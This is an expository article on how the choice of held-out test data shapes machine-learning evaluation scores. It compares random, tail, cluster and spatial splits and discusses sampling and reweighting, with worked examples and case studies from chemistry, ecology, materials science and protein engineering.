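# Random splits and held-out tails for testing learned systems on novel inputs

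## What random splits and tail splits measure

Machine learning systems learn to predict from examples. A program might learn from known molecules to predict which new ones will reach the brain, or from past weather to predict tomorrow's. Developers usually judge such a system by its test score, which measures how well it predicts examples kept out of its training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data this way the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

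The choice of which examples to hold out determines what the score means. Most evaluators choose them at random. Another option is to hold out the extremes, such as the 10% of examples with the highest values, and test whether a system trained on the rest can predict them. The same system can score very differently under the two procedures, so anyone planning to rely on it needs to know which score, if either, applies to the cases they will use it for.

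Each example pairs an input, such as a molecule's structure, with a target, the value the system has to predict. The system learns from the examples in the training set, and the test set contains examples kept out of training. Test error is the prediction error averaged over the test set. For a numerical target, the error on each example is commonly the absolute difference between the prediction and the true value. A quantile is a cut point in a ranked list of values. For example, nine tenths of the values lie below the 0.9 quantile.

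### The assumption behind a random split

In a random split the evaluator shuffles one pool of examples and cuts it, often with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Reading the resulting test error as a forecast takes an assumption, which Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, set out formally. Let P be the distribution of cases that the system will meet in use, X an input, Y its true target, f the system's prediction rule and L the penalty for a miss. The quantity of interest is the expected penalty

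R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

Nobody can compute R(f), because P covers cases that have not happened yet. The test error, (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) over n test cases, estimates it. If the test cases are independent draws from P, and nobody used them to fit or choose f, the test error equals R(f) on average and varies less around it as n grows. So training, test and future cases must all come from one distribution. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin note in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) that theoretical guarantees for flexible learning methods also typically require identical training and test distributions.

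Shuffling makes the test cases resemble the pool they were drawn from, but the pool may still differ from future cases. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 stretches of brain-wave recording from 30 people. If an evaluator shuffles the stretches, nearly everyone will have recordings in both the training and test sets. The score will then estimate performance on new recordings of the same 30 people, and it will be a poor guide to performance on anyone else. Repeating the shuffle many times makes the score steadier but does not correct this problem.

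A random split also leaves to chance whether extreme cases fall into the training set or the test set. In *MDAS*, Ghosh, Karmakar and colleagues (2022) fitted a straight line to predict the weight of 4,177 abalone from their height. The data contain two obvious outliers. The line appeared to fit the test set well when both were in the training set, but the measured fit dropped sharply when one was in the test set. If a fifth of the data is held out at random, the most extreme case has a one-in-five chance of being tested.

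### Near-copies and recall

Real pools contain many cases that closely resemble one another, and a random split puts them in both the training and test sets. A system can then score well on a test case by repeating the answer to a near-copy from training. Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, a paper on a software library for splitting data, describe this as a well-documented weakness of the default method. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, review 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and list the choice between random and deliberately hard test sets among 22 recurring concerns. They advise choosing the split according to the purpose of the evaluation.

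In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) tested how well recall alone can predict how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. Researchers commonly train programs for this task on one database, PDBbind, and test them on a separate benchmark, CASF. Because 49% of the test cases had a close match in the training data, this setup has the same effect as a random split, although it isn't one. They wrote an algorithm with no model of binding, which found the five training cases most similar to each test case and averaged their binding strengths. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, which rivalled some published deep-learning systems. A version that compared only the small molecules and ignored the proteins reached 0.707.

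After Graber and colleagues removed the close matches from the training data and reduced repetition within it, the two correlations fell to 0.653 and 0.625. They call the drop dramatic, though the first algorithm's typical error rose by only about 9%. The drops differed more between the two published systems they managed to retrain. Pafnucy fell almost to the level of the look-up algorithm, while GenScore lost much less. An evaluator could not have told from a high score on the original benchmark which of the two was relying on recall.

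*Overrepresentation Bias Leads to Performance Overestimation in Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability Prediction Models* (Ferri and García-Gómez, 2026) separates a model's recall of familiar molecules from the difficulty of predicting unfamiliar ones. The blood-brain barrier keeps most substances in the bloodstream out of the brain, and drug developers want to predict which molecules cross it. Ferri and García-Gómez merged five public collections and removed repeated entries, reducing 27,369 records to 7,845 distinct molecules. Many of these were still near-copies of one another. They compared molecules by their fingerprints, lists of the small substructures each contains, and treated two molecules as near-copies if they shared at least about 94.5% of the substructures found in either.

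They scored models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen molecule that crosses the barrier above a randomly chosen one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.965 on a random test set whose molecules all had core structures that also occurred in training. Its AUC was 0.849 with exact and near matches removed, and 0.818 on out-of-distribution molecules, whose core structures were absent from training.

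Most of the drop therefore came from removing near-copies rather than from testing on new core structures. The further fall to 0.818 is small enough that the 95% intervals of the two lower scores overlap. The pattern was different for a neural network working from the fingerprints. Its score fell from 0.951 to 0.809 without near-copies and then to 0.699 on new core structures, so the second drop was nearly as large as the first.

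The filter could have exaggerated the first drop, but only slightly. Ferri and García-Gómez kept test molecules that nearly matched a training molecule but had the opposite label, so recalling the training label gives the wrong answer on the near matches that remained. In their main experiment, the random forest scored 0.958 on the random test set, 0.856 after they removed test molecules with exactly the same fingerprint as a training molecule (whatever the label), and 0.855 after they also removed the near matches. A shortage of training data does not explain the drop either, because forests trained on 5,883 molecules and on a cleaned set of 3,607 scored almost the same on any given test set.

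The out-of-distribution set in this study is a cluster split, in which the researchers grouped molecules by core structure and kept each group on one side of the split. The set is not a tail split, because a yes-or-no target has no top tenth to hold out. Ferri and García-Gómez also defend testing on molecules similar to those in the training data, provided that near-copies are removed. Chemists refining a promising drug make small changes to a known core, so a test on entirely new cores measures the wrong skill for them.

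### Holding out the tail

A tail split puts every case beyond a chosen quantile into the test set and the rest into the training set. In a target-tail split, the quantile is of the value to be predicted, so the test set might contain every example whose target is above the 0.9 quantile. An evaluator can also split on the inputs. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) takes the two most influential numerical inputs and counts a case as out of range if either lies in its lowest or highest 2.5%. If the two inputs are independent, 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%, of the cases are out of range.

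A tail split is meant to test extrapolation, which is prediction outside the region that the training data cover, whereas a random split mostly tests interpolation, which is prediction within it. Engelke and colleagues explain why a system can be good at interpolation but poor at extrapolation. Flexible methods such as neural networks build in almost no assumptions about how the data arise. This is a strength where examples are dense, because the examples constrain the output, but where there are no examples the output is arbitrary. They cite AI weather models, which generalise less well than physical models to record-breaking events.

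A system may have to extrapolate even when the process that generates its data stays the same. A record flood, for example, can come from the same process as ordinary floods but be so rare that a finite sample usually includes nothing as large. The average error on a random test set can then be a good estimate of the average error in use, yet almost no guide to the error on a record flood.

AI evaluation also has a target-tail problem. To save money, researchers try to predict a language model's full benchmark score from its answers to a fraction of the questions, using statistical methods fitted on previously tested models. New models are often better than all the models used for fitting. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) imitates this by fitting the methods on the weaker half of a set of models and testing them on the top 30%. The average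 error of the method that was most accurate under ordinary conditions rose from about 1.5 to about 10.5. All but one of the elaborate methods did worse than averaging the model's results on a random sample of questions.

The penalty is often smaller. Larson and Shah trained a simple model to rate how similar two sentences are, then moved the pairs with the highest ratings into the test set. The average error was 1.38 times that on a random split. When they held out the pairs whose inputs lay farthest from the centre of the data, it was 1.49 times. This was an early sign that holding out extreme targets is different from holding out distant inputs.

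### A worked example

Take a hundred cases with inputs x = 1, 2, …, 100 and targets y = 2x. One predictor copies the target of the nearest training case. Another fits a straight line to the training cases.

Suppose first that a random fifth of the cases is held out of training. A held-out x nearly always has a neighbour one step away in the training set, and copying that neighbour's target gives an error of 2. Occasionally both neighbours are held out too, which raises the mean error slightly above 2. The copier still looks excellent because the targets run up to 200.

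When the top fifth is held out instead, the training data ends at x = 80, so the copier outputs 160 for every test input. Its error is 2 at x = 81, 4 at x = 82 and so on up to 40 at x = 100, for a mean of 21. The fitted line makes no error on either split.

Under a random split, the copier's mean error on cases above 80 is still about 2, because most of their neighbours are in the training set. Reporting the errors separately for these large cases would therefore not have exposed the copier. A tail split has to withhold the whole region from training.

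The example makes the tail split look good because the data happen to follow the same line above the cut. Suppose instead that y follows 2x up to x = 80 and then stays at 160, as a machine's output might when it reaches capacity. The training data below the cut are identical, but now the copier is right about every held-out case and the line misses by 21 on average.

| Predictor | Random fifth held out, y = 2x | Top fifth held out, y = 2x | Top fifth held out, y levels off at 160 |
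|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the nearest training case | about 2 | 21 | 0 |
| Fitted straight line | 0 | 0 | 21 |

The evaluator could not have known from the training set which predictor would perform best. Engelke and colleagues note that regions without data hold no information, and that any guarantee there needs further assumptions. A good score on a tail split is evidence that a system's built-in assumptions suit that tail, but weaker evidence that they suit inputs further out.

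In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) in effect ran a large version of this example. They turned 100 school arithmetic problems into short programs and used each program to fill a table with inputs and computed answers. From 128 rows per table, they held out either a random fifth or the fifth with the largest answers. The scores below are the percentages of held-out answers that each method got right to the nearest whole number.

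| Method | Random fifth held out | Top fifth held out |
|---|---|---|
| Five nearest neighbours | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5 | 7.8 |
| Quadratic formula fitted to the inputs | 42.0 | 38.0 |
| PySR | 81.9 | 76.1 |

The random forest fails for the same reason as the copier. Each of its trees predicts an average of training targets, so the forest can never predict a value above the largest one. PySR searches for a formula that fits the data. The most informative comparison is between the fitted quadratic and TabPFN, a large neural network pretrained to make predictions from small tables. They are 2.5 points apart on the random split, where an evaluator might reasonably call them equals, and 30 points apart on the tail split. Increasing the data from 128 rows to 2,048 raised TabPFN's score by 22.5 points on the random split but by only 0.4 points on the tail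 split.

Like y = 2x, these tables make extrapolation easier. A program that computes a price applies the same steps to large orders as to small ones, and PySR builds its formulas from the arithmetic operations that such programs use. On tables made from harder competition problems, though, PySR got only 15.7% of the tail right. The answers also contain no noise, so Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem that arises when an evaluator selects noisy cases by their outcomes. In 82.3% of the held-out rows, every main input lay within its training range, so an extreme answer usually did not come from an extreme input.

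### New inputs and new rules

The data a system encounters can change in two ways after testing. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but each input still leads to the same outcomes, as when a clinic begins to see older patients who respond to treatment as older patients always have. Under concept shift, the same inputs lead to different outcomes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a revised treatment protocol, which changes what happens to patients whose records look the same, and adds that in healthcare the two shifts occur together more often than not.

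The size and visibility of a change in inputs don't reliably predict how much it will harm accuracy. Larson and Shah split a set of film-review sentences so sharply that a classifier could tell training sentences from test sentences almost perfectly, yet accuracy on the task did not fall. The two sets differed mainly in sentence length, which made little difference to the task. By contrast, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports that accuracy collapsed when the experimenters permuted the test labels and left the inputs alone, although a detector monitoring the inputs generally registered no change.

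A tail split simulates a change in inputs. It can't simulate a change in the rule relating inputs to outputs, such as a hospital revising its protocol next year, because every case in the pool predates the revision. Beyond the range of the training data, however, the distinction between these two kinds of change no longer holds. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual definition of concept shift has no determinate value where new inputs fall outside the old range. In the worked example, there is no old relationship above x = 80 to compare with a new one. A line that continues and a line that levels off fit the training data equally well, and neither counts as a change in the rule.

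Chen and Xia repair the definition by pairing each new input with old ones, nearby where possible, and averaging the differences in outcome. In the example, their measure is 100 if y = 2x continues and 79 if y levels off, so it is larger in the case where the fitted line makes no error. The measure is defined beyond the training range, but it does not show whether a particular system will extrapolate correctly there.

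## Deciding which inputs the score must speak for

Before splitting any data, an evaluator needs to decide which inputs the score should describe. These inputs are the deployment population. A usable definition names the units, the place and the period, as in "every adult in Maryland this year" or "every square kilometre of a forest". A score that is accurate for one population can be badly wrong for another.

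Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. A random split of the West Virginia data would correctly estimate the model's accuracy in that state, but a Maryland agency that relied on it would overestimate accuracy by about nine percentage points.

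### Three aims

The simplest aim is to estimate average performance on new cases from the process that produced the pool. A random split does this if the test cases are independent of the training cases. With data like the brain-wave recordings, that means splitting by person, so that no one's recordings appear in both sets.

A more demanding aim is to estimate average performance on a known new population, such as Maryland. The evaluator can obtain these inputs, even if measuring their true outcomes is slow or expensive. The right test set is a random sample of them with measured outcomes. More data from West Virginia won't help, because a larger random split only makes the estimate for West Virginia more precise.

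Sometimes an evaluator wants to know how a system will behave under conditions that nobody can sample yet, such as a flood larger than any on record. No test can estimate the system's average score under those conditions, because there are no cases to average. The evaluator can still run a stress test, such as a tail split, by withholding some of the available data as a stand-in for the missing conditions and examining how the system fails on it.

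The score from a tail split is also an average, but it doesn't forecast average performance in use, because the split doesn't match the conditions a system will face. It trains the system only on cases below the 0.9 quantile and tests it only on cases above. Developers usually retrain on all their data before release, including the tail, and most later cases then fall within the range of that data, with perhaps a few beyond it.

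The copier from the worked example above, which repeats the target of the nearest training case, missed by 21 on average when the top fifth was held out. Suppose its developer retrains it on all hundred cases and y = 2x continues to hold. It will miss by 21 on average on new inputs from 101 to 120, and by 101 on new inputs from 101 to 200. The tail split exposed the copier's weakness but could not have shown how large its errors would be, because that depends on how far the new inputs lie beyond the training range.

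### Sampling from the deployment population

Statisticians have a standard remedy for a known population, called probability sampling. Suppose the population has N units and the system's error on unit i is eᵢ. The evaluator wants the mean squared error over all of them,

M = (1/N) Σ eᵢ².

In a probability sample, every unit has a nonzero chance πᵢ of being selected, and the evaluator knows this chance for each selected unit. If all the chances are equal, the sample's mean squared error equals M on average over repeated draws. If the evaluator samples some units more heavily, they can correct for it by dividing each selected unit's squared error by its πᵢ, summing the results and dividing by N.

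This result holds regardless of how the developers chose the training data or how similar the units are to one another. A sampled test case may closely resemble a training case, which is acceptable because the population contains such cases in about the same proportion as the sample.

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of a system's performance on the population the evaluator samples from. This is an unbiased estimate of performance in use if the evaluator samples from the deployment population (for an AI assistant, its real conversations), but not if the sample comes from a training pool that differs from that population.

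### The dispute over maps

Much of the argument about this choice has been among ecologists who make maps. They measure something, such as the mass of living wood, at a limited number of sites, train a model to predict it from satellite images and climate records, and use the model to fill in every cell of a map. The deployment population is unusually clear because it consists of the cells on the map. The inputs are known for every cell, but the true outcomes are known only at the measured sites.

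Map-makers usually test their models by cross-validation. They divide the pool into, say, ten parts, hold out each part in turn while training on the other nine, and combine the errors. If they choose the parts at random, this amounts to ten random splits.

Two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although the models behind both had reportedly tested well. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) blamed the way the models had been tested. Neighbouring patches of forest have similar biomass, climate and appearance from space, so a randomly chosen test patch nearly always has similar neighbours in the training set.

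To demonstrate this, they took inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries, averaged them into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares, and trained a random forest to predict biomass from 36 satellite and environmental variables. Random cross-validation gave an R², the share of the variation in biomass that the predictions account for, of 0.53 and a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. When they grouped the squares into 44 clusters by location and held out whole clusters, R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Predicting the training average everywhere would have given an error of 82 tonnes.

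They also varied the distance by deleting all the training data within a chosen radius of each of 1,000 test squares. R² was about 0.50 with nothing deleted, about 0.15 at 50 km, and close to zero beyond 100 km. A model given only the coordinates of each square did about as well as the full model at every radius, so the satellite and climate variables seem to have helped mainly by identifying the neighbourhood.

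Roberts et al. (2017) had already made a general case for holding out blocks of ecological data. They pointed out that popular methods such as random forests and neural networks offer no way to account within the model for dependence between observations, so researchers have to account for it in the test.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that these tests are the wrong way to measure a map's accuracy, which is its average error over all its cells. Many cells lie near a training site, but holding out whole blocks tests the model only on distant ones. It can also remove an entire type of environment from training, so that the model has to extrapolate in the test where it would not on the map. Ecologists who use blocks want test sites far enough from the training sites to be independent, but close enough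 that the model does not have to extrapolate. Wadoux and colleagues see no way to meet both conditions and recommend probability sampling instead.

They tested their argument on a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon basin, treating an existing biomass map as the truth so they could compute the real error over every cell. They drew 500 training sites, fitted a random forest, estimated its error by several methods, and repeated this 500 times for each of three site layouts. Estimates from a separate random sample of 500 cells were correct on average and varied little. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training sites were evenly or randomly spread, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. The two spatial methods overestimated the error.

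The settings explain part of that pessimism. Wadoux and colleagues followed the procedure of Ploton and colleagues and used an exclusion radius of 350 km, slightly more than the distance over which biomass was correlated. A circle of that radius around a test site well inside the area covers a quarter of the map. Hardly any cell would be that far from its nearest training site when 500 training sites are spread evenly.

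The experiment also does not show that 0.14 was too low a score for central Africa, where the forest inventories form dense clusters with wide gaps between them. A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (De Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022), suggests that the objection is much weaker there. They mapped biomass and soil carbon in western Europe with five layouts of about 5,000 sites, repeating each layout 100 times. When the sites were not clustered, random cross-validation came within 10% of the true error in nearly every repetition, while holding out blocks overestimated the error every time.

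One of their layouts copied the pattern of the central African inventories, including the gaps. On that layout, random cross-validation was strongly optimistic. Holding out blocks came closest to the truth, though still with some bias. De Bruin and colleagues warn that nobody can tell in advance how large the blocks should be. For such cases, they recommend collecting more data or mapping a smaller area.

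Some defenders of spatial tests reply that they are validating the model rather than the map. Wadoux and colleagues complain that nobody has defined what that means, but the three aims suggest a definition. Deleting training data at increasing distances is a good stress test, and it showed that the African model had learned little that would transfer to a new region. However, it is a mistake to read any one of the resulting scores as the accuracy of a particular map.

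### Matching the test to the map

If error grows with distance from the training data, a map's accuracy depends on how far its cells are from the nearest training site, so the test should reproduce those distances. Milà, Mateu, Pebesma and Meyer developed a method for this in 2022, and *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to large data sets.

Their algorithm first measures the distance from each map cell to the nearest training site. Let G(r) be the share of cells whose distance is at most r. It then tries many ways of grouping the training sites into parts, from a few large blocks to many small clusters, and for each one computes G*(r), the share of held-out sites with a remaining training site within r. It picks the grouping with the smallest total gap between the two curves,

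W = ∫ |G*(r) − G(r)| dr.

If the training sites are not clustered relative to the map, the algorithm simply returns random parts.

They tried this on simulated maps of the Iberian Peninsula, where it gave fairly reliable estimates of accuracy for every site layout. The gap W accounted for at least 60% of the variation in the estimates' error. In a second simulation, covering much of Europe, it accounted for only 28%, and the method overestimated accuracy when sites were strongly clustered. Geographical distance is evidently only part of what makes a cell hard to predict. The method also requires knowing the area to be mapped before training begins, so it can't help an evaluator who doesn't know where the system will be used.

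In the most recent overview, *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) note how much the score can depend on the choice of test. For a global map of soil nematodes (microscopic worms), R² was 0.46 under random cross-validation and 0.19 under a spatial version. For a map of a leaf trait, it was 0.62 and 0.30. They reran the Amazon experiment with two more layouts, including one where all the training sites lay outside the area to be mapped. The table combines their findings with those of the earlier simulations they review.

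| Training sites | Random parts held out | Spatial blocks held out | Distances matched to the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread at random over the map | about right | too pessimistic | about right |
| Clustered within the map | too optimistic | too pessimistic unless clustering is strong | about right in most cases |
| All in a different region | too optimistic | too optimistic | too optimistic |

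The bottom row matters most for tail splits. When the map lay wholly outside the training region, even holding out large blocks overestimated the model's performance. A held-out block or tail still comes from the pool, and inputs from outside the pool may differ from the training data more than parts of the pool differ from each other.

For such cases the 2026 overview recommends a method by Meyer and Pebesma, who limit the map to an "area of applicability". They measure how much each cell's inputs differ from the training data, and exclude cells that differ more than the test cases did. Random cross-validation gives high scores, but its test cases are all close to training cases, so those scores apply to a much smaller area.

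The two camps now agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Linnenbrink and colleagues accept that only a probability sample of the map gives an unbiased estimate, and that every form of cross-validation is a substitute. The camps still disagree about which substitute to use when a probability sample is too expensive.

### Reweighting test cases

An evaluator who knows how the deployment population differs from the pool can also correct the score after testing. If p(x) is the density of inputs of type x in the deployment population and q(x) is their density among the test cases, the evaluator gives each test case the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). Inputs that are more common in deployment than among the test cases then count for more. If L is the error on a test case, the average of w(x)L over the test cases estimates the average error in deployment.

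Suppose a model predicts air pollution, and 80 of its 100 test sites are in cities, while 90% of the map is countryside.

| Type of site | Test sites | Average error | Share of the map | Weight per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 80 | 10 | 10% | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 |
| Countryside | 20 | 4 | 90% | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 |

The plain average error is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. The weighted average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the unweighted test made the map look almost twice as bad as it is. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because 20 sites now carry 90% of the weight. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 25, so the weighted estimate is roughly as precise as one from 25 equally weighted sites.

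*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) gives a real example of this problem from Germany. Half of the 503 stations measuring nitrogen dioxide were in the 2% most densely populated areas, where pollution is harder to predict. Weighting usually lowered the estimated error by 15 to 35%, but the effective sample size was only 63.

No one knows the true error of the German map, so this case can't confirm the lower figure. The evidence for weighting comes from simulations, where Brenning and Suesse could compute the true error. Weighted tests were nearly unbiased for every layout of sites they tried, but only when the weights reflected both the environment and the distance to the nearest training site, and when the tests included enough distant cases. They created distant cases by deleting training data within varying distances of each test site.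 Matching on more variables, in finer categories, made the weights far more unequal, which cut the effective sample size for clustered sites from 58% of the nominal size to 13%.

The weights also depend on the unit. The German figures average over squares of land, but a health agency concerned with what people breathe should average over people, most of whom do not live in sparsely populated countryside. The unweighted error, which is dominated by cities, may be closer to that average. The same map can therefore have two correct error figures that differ greatly, and the evaluator has to choose the population before looking at either.

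Weighting fails where the pool holds no cases of the kind needed. Suppose a tenth of the map in the example is high mountains, with no test sites in them, and the rest has the same mix of city and countryside as before. For mountains q(x) is zero, so the weight would be 0.1/0, which is undefined. If the model's average error in the mountains is m, the error over the whole map is 0.9 × 4.6 + 0.1m = 4.14 + 0.1m. That comes to 4.6 if mountains are as easy as the rest and 8.1 if m is 40. The test data provide no evidence for choosing between these values. An evaluator who drops the mountains and rescales the weights in effect assumes that m is 4.6.

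Inputs beyond the range of the pool pose the same problem as the mountains. Brenning and Suesse say their method may not work for rare extreme events. De Bruin and colleagues weighted sites by how sparsely their surroundings had been sampled, and found that weighting could not make up for large gaps.

Reweighting also assumes that a given type of input is as hard to predict in deployment as it was in the test. Cai and colleagues divide a drop in accuracy into three parts: a larger share of familiar but difficult cases, a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in training. Reweighting West Virginia's test cases can reproduce the effect of Maryland having more of the people the model already found difficult. But it takes data from Maryland to show that people with the same recorded characteristics are more often employed there,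 or to test the model on kinds of people who are absent from West Virginia.

### Weighting by similarity in biochemistry

Drug developers often know the inputs in a new population but not the outcomes. For example, they may have a library of thousands of molecules and want to find the model that will best predict which ones damage DNA. *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain* (Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues, ICLR 2025) adapts the weighting idea to this situation.

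Their procedure starts by splitting the labelled data several times. Each split has a similarity threshold, and no test molecule may resemble any training molecule more closely than the threshold allows. To achieve this without discarding data, the algorithm links every pair of molecules above the threshold, finds the groups that these links connect, and moves whole groups into the test set, smallest first. Training and scoring a model on every split gives a curve of performance against similarity. The evaluator then finds, for each molecule in the library, its similarity to the closest training molecule. If h(t) is the share of the library at similarity level t and s(t) is the model's score there, the final score is

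AU-GOOD = Σ h(t) s(t).

The name stands for the area under the "generalisation out-of-distribution" curve. With two similarity levels, model A might score 0.5 on unfamiliar molecules and 0.9 on familiar ones, while model B scores 0.65 and 0.75. For a library that is 80% unfamiliar, A gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 and B gets 0.67. For a library that is 80% familiar, A gets 0.82 and B gets 0.73. The better model therefore depends on the library. Evaluating a new library takes no retraining, since only the shares h(t) change.

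Fernández-Díaz and colleagues applied this to a library of known drugs. When predicting DNA damage, a nearest-neighbour method did worse than the other methods on unfamiliar molecules, as expected of a method that copies from similar training examples. An evaluator who looked only at the hardest split would have rejected it, but it came second of four overall because most of the library resembled the training data.

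The framework assumes that performance varies with the chosen measure of similarity, and the paper checks this. On one of the six data sets, which covers how well molecules pass through an artificial membrane, performance barely varied with any measure tried, so the paper leaves that data set out of its comparison of models. The other five required three different measures. The curve also stops at the lowest similarity threshold that still leaves a test set of reasonable size, so there is no measured score for library molecules less similar to the training data than that.

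Fernández-Díaz and colleagues did not test in the laboratory whether the model with the highest AU-GOOD predicts best on a new library. Doing so would require measured outcomes for molecules from that library, ideally a random sample.

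## Choosing what to hold out

An evaluator who cannot sample the deployment population has to pick part of the existing data to stand in for it. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* advises choosing test data as close as possible to the future use. This is difficult because new cases can differ from the training data in several ways, and most splits are designed around only one.

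| What the evaluator holds out | Future use it imitates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme target values | Searching for something better than any known example | The inputs may be quite ordinary |
| Extreme values of one input | Operating outside the tested range, such as at a higher temperature | The other inputs may stay ordinary |
| Large cases | Moving from small molecules, which are cheap to study, to large ones | The target often changes with size |
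| Unfamiliar structures | Screening a library of new kinds of molecules | The result depends on how the evaluator measures similarity |
| Later cases | Using today's model on next year's cases | Several things change at once, and many data sets have no dates |

### One collection of polymers under four splits

The choice of what to hold out can change the measured error severalfold. In *What Random Splits Measure in Polymer Glass-Transition Prediction*, Han, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the temperature at which a polymer changes from glassy to rubbery. They split 7,367 polymers in four ways, each for a different use, and trained the same kinds of model on each split. The errors below are for gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees.

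| What they held out | Use it imitates | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | Another polymer like those in the collection | 23.9 K |
| Groups of polymers that share a ring structure or backbone | A new structural group | 28.5 K |
| A whole named family, such as the polyimides | A family that nobody has measured | 43.3 K |
| The fifth with the highest temperatures | A polymer that withstands more heat than any in training | 79.5 K |

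A designer adding a new side group to a well-studied polyester can expect an error like those near the top of the table. For a designer working with an entirely new backbone, the third row is a better guide. The error in the last row would be far too pessimistic for that designer if the new polymers have ordinary transition temperatures. The test polymers in the second row were also structurally new in a formal sense, yet the error rose by less than 5 K, so a test set labeled "structurally new" may not be much harder to predict.

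### Extreme targets and unfamiliar inputs

An input can have an extreme target value without being unusual itself, and vice versa. Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, tested the two separately. Their 9,024 layered compounds pair each of 188 host frameworks with each of 48 elements inserted between the layers, so a compound with an extreme value will often have a host that also appears in training with a different element.

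The target was formation energy, which measures how stable a compound is. The study compared CGCNN, a neural network trained as a whole for the task, with a simple regression that used features from three networks pretrained on other data. The table gives root-mean-square errors in electronvolts (eV) per atom.

| What they held out | Simple regression on pretrained features | CGCNN |
|---|---|---|
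| Random compounds | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| Whole hosts | 0.099 | 0.120 |
| Energies below −1.7 or above 0.1 | 0.205 | 0.378 |
| Every host with at least one compound past the energy threshold | 0.199 | 0.308 |

Testing on new hosts roughly doubled both methods' errors. Testing on extreme energies multiplied CGCNN's error by six, because its predictions stayed close to the range it had trained on. The choice of split also affects how the two methods compare. The regression's error was 18% lower than CGCNN's on new hosts and 46% lower on extreme energies.

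Both errors were slightly lower on the last split than on the energy split, even though the last split was supposed to be the hardest because it combines new hosts with extreme energies. This is probably because moving whole hosts into the test set also moves their compounds with ordinary energies. Adding a second condition to a split can therefore make the test easier.

Most of the new hosts were also not very unusual. The errors that stood out came from two of them, a compound of yttrium and oxygen, and graphite. Graphite is the only electrically neutral host in the collection, so the training data contains almost no similar bonding, even though carbon is common there.

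Predictions can fail even when both the input and the target look ordinary. *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) tests models on property cliffs, where two molecules have nearly the same structure but very different properties. The held-out target values overlap heavily with the training values, so extrapolation to extreme values does not explain the errors. Neither a cluster split nor a tail split is designed to find such cases.

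Holding out extreme target values therefore does not by itself test a model on inputs that are structurally far from its training data. In the arithmetic tables that Cheng and colleagues built, for instance, most of the extreme answers came from inputs within the training ranges. The same caution applies to the BOOM benchmark for molecular properties, which also holds out extreme targets. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model copes with unfamiliar inputs has to measure how unfamiliar the held-out inputs are.

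### Four verdicts on the same proteins

Protein engineers replace some of a natural protein's amino acids, the units that make up its chain, and measure how well each variant works. Gelman, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering*, tested nine prediction methods on 11 sets of such measurements. Among them was their own METL, a neural network that learns first from physics simulations and then from the measurements. They built four kinds of split:

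- **Mutation:** train on 80% of the specific substitutions and test on variants made only from the other 20%.
- **Position:** train on changes at 80% of the sites in the chain and test on variants changed only at the other sites.
- **Regime:** train on variants with one substitution and test on variants with two.
- **Score:** train on variants that score below the natural protein and test on those that score above it.

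The score split is a target-tail split with the cut at the natural protein's score. Gelman and colleagues measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the variants in exactly the right order and 0 if the predicted and measured orders are unrelated.

| Split | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Mutation | About 0.70 to 0.78 for the five methods that did well |
| Position | 0.65 for ProteinNPT and 0.59 for the protein-specific version of METL, the two best |
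| Regime | Above 0.75 for most models trained on the measurements, 0.67 for ProteinNPT |
| Score | Below 0.3 for every method on most of the data sets |

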